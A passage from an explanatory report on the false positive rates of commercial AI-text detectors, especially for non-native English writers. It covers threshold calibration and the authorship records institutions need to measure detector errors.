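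This is good evidence that the best commercial detectors are far more accurate than many of the open ones in academic studies. But the passages were reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés, with no student essays, and the study did not separate native from non-native writers. It also left out Turnitin. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin had declined to make its detector available for testing.

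Two later tests have a similar gap because they don't report results by first language. Epoch AI, a research group, ran three commercial detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treated as free of AI text. The admissions study is the strongest independent test from 2026 that compares likely non-native writers with others on leading commercial detectors. It found no difference in false positives, but its sample was limited.

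Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution choose a "policy cap", such as a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, and adjust the threshold until the detector meets it. A cap on the overall rate can hide a large gap between native and non-native English writers. If 90 per cent of writers are native and have a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, the detector will meet a 0.5 per cent cap even if the rate for non-native writers is 3.2 per cent.

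*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold gave very different false positive rates on different kinds of text, and recommended a separate calibration and test for non-native writers. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, resetting the threshold on unseen human writing cut false flags from 76 to 8 per thousand, although the confidence interval for the lower figure ran from 1 to 37. A university could set one threshold at which every group meets the cap on false positives, and apply it to all students. This would miss more AI text, but the university would not need to sort students by first language before judging their work.

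### Records an institution would need

An institution can measure its own false positive rates only if it has some texts whose authorship it can establish without the detector, for example from drafts and revision histories. Hao notes that people normally pause, backtrack and revise as they write, and that these traces largely disappear when somebody pastes or retypes a finished text. Second-language writers may pause and revise differently, so reviewers should not assume that one typing pattern is normal for everyone.

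Estimating a detector's false positive rate requires checking unflagged texts as well as flagged ones. Suppose reviewers establish that 8 of the 188 flagged texts by non-native writers were human-written. They know how reliable the flags were, but not the false positive rate, because they don't know how many of the 812 unflagged texts are human-written. If they also examine a random 100 unflagged texts and find two or three written by AI, they can estimate that about 790 of the 812 are human-written. The false positive rate is then about 8 in 800, or 1 per cent. Collecting drafts from every writer in advance would prevent the results from depending on who happened to keep them.

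Supervised essays give firmer evidence of authorship, but a single university may have too few of them. Telling a false positive rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent requires about 2,300 writers per group. A university with 400 new non-native students a year would need almost six years to reach that number. It could instead pool results with other universities, or compare raw scores rather than flags.

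Essays from before ChatGPT are another source, and detector companies are less likely to have trained on a university's unpublished coursework than on public collections. The native and non-native essays should come from the same assignments and files. In Kirichenko's collection of Russian texts, knowing a text's source was usually enough to separate human from machine writing perfectly. The admissions researchers found that removing headers, essay prompts and formatting marks changed GPTZero's verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An institution should therefore keep the exact text the detector received.

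Each record should also include the detector's version, raw score and threshold, the assignment, the text's length, the AI help the rules allowed, the student's language background, the reason for the check and the outcome of any review. Recording the reason shows whether staff screened everyone or only students they suspected. Karr and colleagues add that institutions must follow privacy law before they upload student work to an outside company.
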